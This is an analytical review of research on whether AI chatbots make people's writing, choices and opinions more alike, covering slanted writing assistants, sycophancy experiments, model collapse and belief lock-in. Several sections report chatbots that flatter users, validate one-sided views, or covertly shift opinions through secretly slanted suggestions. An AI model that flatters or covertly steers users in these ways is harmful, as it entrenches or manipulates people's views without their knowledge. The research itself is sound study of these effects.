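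The researchers also trained programs to guess writers' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Rewriting made the programs more likely to attribute speeches in the US Congress to older members, men and Democrats. The accuracy score for age fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from random guessing. Part of this drop may be because the programs weren't trained on rewritten text.

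The study also lists some links between word use and personality as disappearing after rewriting, though they hardly change. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer significant.

刘 cites a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles which found that papers have become more alike in content and style since ChatGPT's launch. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) reports that American scientists who use generative AI to help write grant applications tend to propose topics closer to recently funded projects. At the National Institutes of Health, applications with heavy AI use also won funding more often.

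If AI causes the shift, it would be a new route to cumulative advantage, because topics that win grants would attract more applications, which would then win more grants. But the association could also arise because scientists who pursue safe topics are quicker to use AI.

### When the model does the choosing

People who write with a chatbot still decide what to keep, but an AI agent that books a restaurant or orders a book can make the choice for them. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied how much this would change what people end up with.

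Their first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the person already followed. A generic agent knew nothing about the user, while a personalized one had the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Compared with a random pick from each pair, both agents favoured more popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one. These effects are small, and the study did not compare the agents' choices with the users' own, since nobody asked the users to choose.

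In the second study, 348 people made their own choices, each picking 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Some saw the items in random order, and others in an order set by ChatGPT, which either was or wasn't given information about the person. The order had almost no effect on how unusual or varied their choices were. The Music Lab experiments found much larger effects from a ranked list, but their participants didn't know the songs and could see how many other people had downloaded each one.

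Matz and colleagues then had agents choose from the same catalogues without involving the person. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' choices differed from people's own.

| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of categories in one person's list | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Variety of content in one person's list | +0.29 | −0.18 |

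The generic agent strongly favoured popular items, so people who relied on it would end up with much the same films. The personalized agent chose less popular items than people chose for themselves, but kept each person to a narrower range. Training separate models on different users' ratings similarly preserves differences between people but not variety for each person.

Even with personalization, people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents, unless the agent had seen what they chose from the same catalogue. Agents that picked one item at a time chose more popular and less varied items than agents that picked a whole list at once. Chatbots similarly give more varied answers when a user asks for several together.

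In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz says the agents have conventional taste because they predict the most likely next word, which is "by definition" average. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that predicts words accurately and draws them at random according to their probabilities would sometimes name obscure films too. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the model trained only on prediction didn't make essays significantly more alike. Prediction may make popular films the most likely answers, but later training or the way a model selects its answers probably determines how often it names them.

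### From expression to thought

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that language models make people's perspectives and reasoning more alike, as well as their wording, because language carries perspectives and ways of reasoning. In their view, models reproduce the language and values that dominate their training text, which come largely from wealthy, English-speaking societies, and people absorb these patterns as they write and solve problems with the same few models.

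They expect this to affect even people who never use a chatbot. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a university news article about the paper, Sourati says that someone surrounded by people who speak and think in a certain way "would feel a pressure to align with them". The paper also suggests that models' tendency to reason in explicit steps could discourage more intuitive thinking.

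The evidence on writing only partly supports the inference from more similar expression to more similar thought. In the rewriting experiment, which Sourati also led, style became more uniform while each text kept its meaning, so expression can converge without the ideas converging. Padmakumar and He found that writers' own phrases and arguments stayed as varied as before, at least within a single session. Doshi and Hauser's stories did become more alike in content, but a writer who accepts an idea from GPT-4 may still be able to think of others.

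Evidence that people are becoming more alike is stronger if the effect lasts after they stop using the model. Only a few studies in De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis gave people a new creative task after they had used AI, and these people's ideas remained more alike than those of people who had not used it. According to Dolan, the researchers regard this as preliminary and compare it to fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have afterwards. An example from a textbook or teacher can have the same effect, but a chatbot can show similar examples to millions of people at once.

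刘 reports that more people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, and that some researchers expect people's desire to be distinctive will keep culture from becoming too uniform. But people who avoid the same words may still write alike if they choose the same replacements.

To test the argument convincingly, researchers could randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for several months and others to use none, then have everyone write and solve problems unaided. If the chatbot users' texts were more alike than the other group's only in style, they would have picked up a manner of writing. If their arguments and solutions were also more alike, using the chatbot would have made their thinking more alike too.

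## Do users' opinions move toward one another?

People who pick up a chatbot's phrases and ideas may still disagree with one another as much as before. Opinions converge only if the spread of views narrows, but most experiments on chatbots and opinion measure whether the average view moves. A persuasive assistant can narrow the spread, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending largely on whether it tells everyone the same thing or adapts to each user's view.

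### A shared view or an echo

Suppose a conversation moves each user a fraction λ of the way toward the view the assistant expresses. Opinions count from the midpoint of a scale, so supporters have positive numbers and opponents negative ones. If x is the user's opinion and a is the assistant's view, the user's new opinion is

(1 − λ)x + λa

If all users hear the same view, a is a constant. It may shift the average opinion, but the difference between any two users shrinks to 1 − λ times its former size. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, therefore shrinks to (1 − λ)² times its former size, which is 81 percent when λ is 0.1.

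Now suppose the assistant voices each user's own leaning at double strength, so a is 2x. A user at +2 hears +4 and moves to +2.2, while a user at −2 moves to −2.2. Variance rises to 121 percent of its starting value, although the assistant is as persuasive as before. More generally, if the assistant multiplies each user's leaning by k, variance is multiplied by (1 − λ + λk)². Opinions converge if k is between 0 and 1 and diverge if it is above 1.

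| What the assistant expresses (λ = 0.1) | Variance after one conversation | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| The same view to everyone | 81% | 12% |
| A random view, as varied as users' own | 82% | 17% |
| The user's leaning at half strength | 90% | 36% |
| The user's leaning unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| The user's leaning at double strength | 121% | 673% |

The last column assumes that each conversation's effect lasts, and it ignores the ends of the scale.

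In this model, an assistant that always says the same thing brings users' opinions together only slightly faster than one whose views vary at random, as widely as the public's. An assistant can also side with users somewhat and still draw them together, as long as it expresses their leanings more weakly than they hold them.

Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat version usually gave both sides of a contested question. A chatbot that does this expresses something like the midpoint to everyone. In the model, it could therefore bring equal numbers of supporters and opponents closer together without changing the average opinion.

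### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

The best-known evidence that language models move users' opinions in a common direction comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without assistance, and the others saw suggested continuations from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

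People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both small effects by the usual standard. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

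The favourable assistant moved the average answer but hardly changed the spread, according to a rough estimate from the survey answers. In the control group, 33 percent said no, 35 percent said yes and the rest were undecided. Counting no as −1, undecided as 0 and yes as 1 gives a variance of 0.68. With the favourable assistant, the reported effect size implies that about 25 percent said no, which gives a variance of about 0.66.

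If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way toward "yes", an average shift of this size would have cut the variance to about 0.46. If the assistant had instead fully persuaded 18 percent of those who didn't already agree with it, and nobody else had moved, the variance would have been about 0.70, which is much closer to the estimate. Persuasion may therefore work by changing a few people's minds completely. In that case, with these figures, the variance would fall below its original level only once the assistant had persuaded about 30 percent of those who didn't already agree. But a question with only three answers can't register small changes of opinion, so the experiment doesn't rule out that everyone moved slightly.

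Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Those whose AI suggestions favoured testing ended up nearly half a point more favourable to it, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the information alone doesn't explain the effect.

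The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. Opinions again shifted toward the assistant's slant, but not in the control group.

Participants who were warned about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards, shifted their opinions as much as those who weren't warned. But in a simulated medical diagnosis task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people acquired from an AI. Warnings may have worked there because people could check a diagnosis against the tissue sample in front of them, which isn't possible with an opinion on the death penalty.

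Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The reported results are shifts in the average opinion, so they support the weaker claim that a biased assistant can move many people in one direction. Such a shift could matter a great deal even if people's opinions don't become more alike. Naaman points out that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could be enough to decide an election.

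### What an assistant does without a hidden instruction

The researchers chose the slant in all of these studies, so the experiments measured how far an assistant can shift people's opinions, not what a model trained on human ratings does by default. Text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, as janus later learned.

Without hidden instructions to favor one side, the assistant in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues would probably have helped both sides write more of what they were already writing. At first, the researchers instructed the model only once, before the participant's text. But when participants argued strongly for the other side, the model continued their argument instead of opposing it, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep the model on its assigned side.

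USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion paper by Yalda Daryani and others, who find that ordinary models tend to reflect Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives. They attribute this partly to ratings, saying that companies hire raters in many countries but train them to apply standardized Western criteria. Ratings made this way could plausibly move users from different cultures toward the same views. But the paper reviews other studies and doesn't measure whether users' opinions have moved closer together.

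Users can also influence the model during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned each of 266 participants one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants read a statement that opposed their opinion. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. For some of these debates, the researchers also gave GPT-4o the participant's background and general opinions.

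| Average change on a five-point scale | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot did not change their opinions significantly more than those who only read a statement. The chatbots' positions shifted a good deal, usually toward neutral rather than all the way to the user's side. The gap between person and chatbot narrowed in 133 of the 166 debates. The chatbot moved further than the person in 89 of these, and the person moved further in 36.

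In the model above, a chatbot that firmly opposed every user would have a k of −1, and a λ of 0.1 would cut the variance to 64 percent of its original value. This chatbot began that way but opposed users less firmly as the conversation went on, which weakens its pull. The study can't show whether people's opinions converged, because it counts a one-point move the same in either direction. It does show that a user's agreement with a chatbot at the end of a conversation is poor evidence that the chatbot persuaded the user.

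### Flattery and extreme opinions

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, can lead a chatbot to tell different people different things. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested its effects in three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control, then talked to either an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their beliefs, or one that challenged them.

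Brief conversations with validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. People also preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased. The change in attitudes came from one-sided facts, whereas people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. A chatbot that stopped flattering its users could therefore still entrench their opinions if it kept selecting facts that suit them.

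But the ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes, according to a summary of the study in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The stronger results come from chatbots that the researchers had instructed to validate or challenge users, so these results have the same limitation as those from the slanted writing assistants.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three instructed versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. Their 200 participants discussed social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows how often a discussion changed a participant's opinion at all, moved it away from the neutral midpoint or made the participant less confident.

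| Chatbot | Any change | Away from neutral | Less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| Ordinary | 38% | 28% | 4% |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 36% | 28% | 7% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 39% | 26% | 10% |

Three quarters of the opinion changes with the ordinary chatbot were moves away from neutral, about the same share as with the sycophantic versions. The share was about half with the accuracy-first version. This suggests that an ordinary chatbot already has much of the effect of a sycophantic one. The evidence is only suggestive because the study had no group without a chatbot, and people may come to hold their views more strongly whenever they have to defend them. Also, participants who started at the midpoint could only move away from it.

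More extreme opinions aren't necessarily more spread out. If four people who answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale all end up at 5, their opinions are more extreme on average but identical. Sycophancy widens the spread mainly when people start on different sides of an issue.

If both people in a quarrel consult the same chatbot, it may tell each of them that they are not to blame. Naveed and Fain gave their chatbots 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair telling one conflict from both sides. The ordinary chatbot cleared both narrators of blame in 25 percent of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63 percent.

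In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If both people in a conflict talked to the same sycophantic model, their opinions would probably move further apart.

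### Do ratings reward agreement?

If people rate a chatbot higher for agreeing with them, training on those ratings should make it sycophantic. Naveed and Fain cite Sharma and others, who found that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when these are no more truthful. On a five-point scale, Naveed and Fain's own participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Yet in a separate test, after a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot, the accuracy-first version gave a correct final answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version. The accuracy-first instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

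Users don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one (0.07 points lower on a five-point scale). Training on ratings may therefore push a model only to a certain level of agreement, and current models may already be close to it.

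OpenAI went past that level in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. The following month, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it.

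The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy, though OpenAI didn't isolate their effect. It also shows why pooling ratings doesn't always push users toward one view. Supporters and opponents of a policy may both give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. A model trained on their combined ratings can then learn to agree with each user and give the two groups opposite answers. The same training could make answers to a neutral question more alike while making answers to opinionated users less alike.

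### An agreeable chatbot that narrowed the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to measuring the spread of opinions directly. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of a $3 payment to share with a stranger, how much to invest in shares and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. For each decision, participants first indicated which of two directions they leaned. They then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The opening message usually revealed the participant's leaning to the chatbot.

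The researchers measured how far apart the two leaning groups ended up, in standard deviations of the choices people made alone.

| Condition | Chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still brought the two groups closer together. The more sycophantic one left them about as far apart as they would have been without it. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the groups apart.

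This result is consistent with the simple model of influence. If 62 percent of a chatbot's points support the user's side, the other 38 percent support the opposing side, and the user had probably overlooked some of those. Overall, the chatbot may express the user's leaning more weakly than the user holds it, which would keep k below 1. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar explanation. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, so at least part of its effect came from useful information.

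The spread among all participants depends on both the gap between the two groups and how much people within each group differ. If the groups were equal in size and the variation within each stayed the same, the ordinary chatbot reduced total variance by about 10 percent. The reduction would be larger if people within each group also moved closer together, and it could disappear if they moved apart. The study also measured choices, few of which were about politics.

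The result probably extends beyond the models in the experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but most favored it less strongly than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment did.

### Repeated use

If the effects of single conversations add up, even a small λ could greatly change public opinion. If they fade within a day, the variance of opinions never falls much below its level after one conversation. None of these experiments followed people's opinions through weeks of use. Williams-Ceci's second experiment began with a survey weeks before the writing task, but Dolan says nobody knows whether the shift in opinion lasts for weeks or months afterwards, or grows with repeated exposure.

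The evidence is mixed on whether repeated exchanges within a single session increase AI's influence on people. In a task with 300 rounds, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people changed their answers in about a third of the rounds in which the AI disagreed with them, and that their own judgements became more biased. Political opinions may well be harder to move than quick impressions of faces. In the debates run by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, both people and chatbots changed their stance less often as the debate continued. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot narrowed the gap about as much in people's last five decisions as in their first five, but each decision was about something new.

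They also found more narrowing among people who use AI at least weekly than among those who use it less. This is some evidence against the idea that regular users become easy to entrench, though regular users may differ from others in many ways besides AI use.

A theoretical argument supports the opposite conclusion. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot affirms a user's idea, the user returns with a bolder version, and the cycle repeats until the user is nearly certain. Suppose a user thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the user's odds that the idea is true, so someone who starts at 50 percent reaches 97 percent after five agreements.

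In the example, this spiral depends on how the user interprets agreement, though the article describes it as guaranteed however sceptical the user is at first. Someone who knew that the chatbot agrees with everything would learn nothing from its agreement and stay at 50 percent. Real users probably discount agreement to some extent, but Rathje and colleagues' finding that people regard validating chatbots as unbiased suggests that many don't discount it enough.

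### Where each effect is likelier

Subject matter alone doesn't predict the direction of opinion change well. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and those without one. Slanted assistants moved people's opinions on both the death penalty and standardized testing. But Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to do more harm on questions tied to a person's identity, and the experiments on politics and personal conflicts give this some support.

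How much information the chatbot has about the user's view may matter more. Someone who asks whether fracking is safe, without hinting at an opinion, gets much the same answer as everyone else who asks that way. Opinions are therefore most likely to converge on unfamiliar questions that people ask neutrally, especially when the answer includes facts they had not considered. They are also likely to converge if people use the same writing assistant and its slant doesn't adapt to what they write.

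Entrenchment is most likely when users announce their opinion, tell their side of a quarrel or use a chatbot that remembers their views. Personalization could make entrenchment more common, since the personalized chatbot in the debate experiment moved toward users' positions more than the standard one did. Personalization would also make entrenchment harder to detect, because two people who disagree would each see only the answers adapted to them.

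## Do users' changed words and views return to the next model?

A chatbot that changes how people write or think could also change its successors, because developers train new models partly on what people write and rate. If each model narrowed the range of its users' words and views, and those users then narrowed the next model's range, a small effect could grow with every generation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) asserts that "three feedback loops now run at once", one of which runs through the words people pick up from models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) concludes only that existing studies suggest a loop is emerging.

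Nobody has shown that a commercial model became narrower because its users had changed. That effect has been found only in mathematical models and simulations. Experiments do show that language models can change what users write, and AI text is reaching the websites from which developers collect training data.

### What goes back into the training data

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

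AI text is least common on the few hundred sites that other important sites link to most, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union. It appears on 11.6 percent of pages on these sites, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. If models learn about unusual local matters mainly from small sites, then AI text is concentrated on the sites whose rare human text is most useful for training.

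Lee cites a 2026 study by Juzek, who tracked how often news articles use 20 words that AI models favour. The words became more frequent in 26 of 34 languages, with an average increase of 15.1 percent. Journalists may have picked up the words, or news sites may be publishing AI-written text. The words can reach the next model either way, but only the first explanation involves people changing the words they use.

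AI text may narrow the style of training data more than its content. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The effective number of distinct essays was 89 for people and 84 for the models when measured by meaning, and 3.3 for people and 1.6 for the models when measured by style. But essays on different topics differ in meaning whoever writes them, so the comparison by meaning could miss a loss of variety within each topic.

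Users' conversations and ratings can also return to the next model. OpenAI lists ChatGPT interactions among its training data for GPT-6 Astra, and its sycophantic update of April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A loop through ratings would require people who have grown used to a model's style to rate that style higher, but there seems to be no study of whether they do.

### When generated text replaces human text

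Suppose one idea appears in only one of 1,000 texts. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the new texts contain the idea, and once it is gone, no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is 84 percent. An idea that started in 100 texts would almost certainly still be there.

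Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They prove that in a simple case like this one, the collection eventually consists of copies of a single item. Each item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so the process needs no preference for common items. Rare items disappear first because a small random loss is enough to remove them.

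Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have given a high probability, along with some odd text that it would never have produced. The models became worse at predicting real text, but only slightly when each generation's training included a random 10 percent of the original data.

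Those two versions of the experiment also differed in how long the models trained, so the human data may not explain the whole difference in their results. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search leaves out rare content even in a single generation, so the experiment may exaggerate how quickly ordinary sampling would lose it.

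### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

If developers keep their old human text and add generated text to it, the share of each word or view settles, as in a Pólya urn, instead of drifting until only one is left.

Kazdan and others proved this for data that follow a bell curve, as Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. If every generation adds 100 examples to the pool, the variance eventually settles at an average of about 98 percent of its original value. With ten examples per generation, it settles at 84 percent. If each generation's examples replace the previous ones instead, the variance falls to zero.

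But accumulation protects variety only if developers add generated examples without favouring any. Qiao and colleagues prove that if a developer keeps only the generated examples closest to some ideal, the variance shrinks to zero even though the original data stay in the pool. Their paper mainly concerns hospitals and banks that judge generated data by their own limited records, but the same mathematics covers selection by human preference, so ratings could turn a harmless loop into one that reduces variety.

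The result is compatible with Ferbach and colleagues' proof that mixing in original data at every round keeps the drift bounded, because the two setups retain different amounts of human data. In Qiao and colleagues' setup, every round adds as many generated examples as there were human ones at the start, so human data make up 10 percent of the pool after nine rounds and 1 percent after 99. A steady supply of new human text would stop that decline. About three quarters of web pages are still free of AI text, so current training is much closer to adding AI text to human text than to replacing it, though the human share is falling.

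### Retraining can move a norm without narrowing it

Users can grow more alike even if nobody retrains the model. Fortune's *visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems running repeatedly without human involvement produced generic content, with no new training. To show that a loop between users and models increases similarity further, researchers therefore need to compare it with a model that never changes.

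Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, make this comparison mathematically. Each writer has a preferred style and settles on a mixture of that style and the model's:

final style = (1 − c) · preferred style + c · model's style

Here c is how strongly the writer conforms. Suppose three writers on their own would choose "crucial" over "important" 10, 20 and 60 percent of the time. The model chooses "crucial" 90 percent of the time, and c is 0.5 for all three writers.

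| Case | Model | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Model that never changes | 90% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| Model retrained on the writers' text | 30% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

Both models halve the gap between the first and third writers, from 50 points to 25. Retraining brings the model back to the writers' average preference but doesn't draw the writers closer together. In this theory, sharing a model causes the convergence, and feeding users' text back into it only changes the point they converge on.

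The conclusion depends on the favourable assumptions that writers never forget the style they prefer and that the retrained model faithfully reproduces their average. The loop could narrow their writing further if they came to prefer the model's style, or if training exaggerated the most common choices, as several experiments suggest it does. Thejaswi and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated writers.

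### How beliefs could become locked in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that people and AI systems that learn from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs and hold them too firmly for new evidence to correct. In their formal model, a group of users and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps measuring it with some random error, so a user who ignored the AI would get closer and closer to the true number.

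The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. The AI forms its estimate partly from what users believe, but users treat it as independent evidence. They become more confident, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and it then makes them more confident still. Beliefs become locked in if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

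The left side is the factor by which confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the AI to the users and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the factor is 1. If both weights rise to 0.11, it is 1.21, and 50 round trips multiply the original confidence by more than 13,000. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so they can't overcome errors from the early rounds. In numerical runs, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth when the factor was 0.9, but settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

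Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but the condition depends heavily on how the AI combines beliefs. In the model, 100 users can give the AI 100 times as much confidence as one user can. If the AI instead divided a total weight of 1 among all its users, the factor would be λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. They acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, so a chatbot with a billion users doesn't automatically meet the condition.

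Users in the model also come to agree when the factor is below 1, because they all find the right answer. A loss of diversity therefore does not by itself show that a group has locked in a false belief.

### A simulated public

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with different views on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a shrinking population is good for the young. The model also played an authority that read everyone's statements and combined them into one view, which it announced. The simulated people then revised their opinions, following instructions about how much to trust the authority.

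On each of the four questions, opinions converged to either about 0.1 or about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and finished around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Repeated runs gave similar results.

Agreement is unsurprising when 100 copies of one model keep reading the same summary and get no outside information. Their shift to an extreme is more interesting, since simple averaging would have left opinions in the middle. The shift could come from the loop or from GPT-4.1 Nano's own leanings. The simulation also involved no retraining, as the authority only read the statements in its prompt.

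### Real conversations before and after an update

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used language models to list the concepts in the rest. A program arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones such as "guided meditation" under broader groups. The main analysis covers the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

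Their diversity score measures how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are unrelated. The researchers tested whether diversity fell over the year, and whether its trend turned downward when the website switched to a new GPT version.

Over the year, diversity among these moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. Diversity rose with use among light users but fell with use among heavy ones. Light users may discover new uses for the chatbot over time, and people who find it unhelpful may leave, which would change who remains in the data.

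The results for new versions were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches for which there were data. Other measures supported this result fairly well for two of the switches, but were ambiguous for the third, to a later version of GPT-3.5. One measure showed a small rise there, just short of statistical significance.

Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 percent of users to check whether the change came from different people joining. All six measures suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main result, based on 181 people, was not one of them.

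A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed abruptly on the same date. But a new version may be better at certain tasks or handle requests differently, and people may start using it for other things. The analysis also assumes that each new version learned from users' recent beliefs. If it did not, a drop in diversity after an update could be a one-way effect of the model on its users.

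The study measures what people talk about, not which side they take. Two users arguing for and against abortion would appear similar because they raise the same concepts, and a user who moved from politics to cooking would appear to have changed even if their opinions had not. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and suggest randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

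### The cost of looking further

Qiu and colleagues took the idea of treating lost diversity as an early warning partly from Andrew Peterson. In his 2024 model of "knowledge collapse", people can search the full range of human knowledge or ask an AI, which is easier but returns mostly mainstream material. If enough of them choose the AI, rare knowledge disappears from public view even though it still exists.

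The result assumes that AI makes common knowledge easier to find than rare knowledge. If an archive search takes eight hours and a chatbot's answer takes one, the archive has to offer something worth the seven extra hours. People who expect that will still go, so collapse isn't automatic. But they may go less often than would be best for everyone, because others also benefit from what they find. Thejaswi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about style, because writers who conform don't consider how their distinctiveness benefited others.

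AI can also make rare sources easier to find. Wright and colleagues found that language models made more varied claims when they had access to web search. If a chatbot can locate an obscure local archive in seconds, Peterson's mechanism would weaken or could even reverse.

### What works against the loop

Several competing models could preserve more ideas than a single model. In the earlier example, a rare idea had an 84 percent chance of disappearing from one line of models within ten generations. If five companies each had an independent line, the chance of it disappearing from all five would be 42 percent. Companies that train on the same web pages, or on one another's models, would tend to lose the same ideas, which would weaken this protection.

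In Thejaswi and colleagues' theory, personalization keeps people different from one another because each person's model learns partly from that person's own writing. Qiu and colleagues object that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and that lock-in doesn't require a large group. Both can be right, since people can stay different from one another while each becomes harder to persuade.

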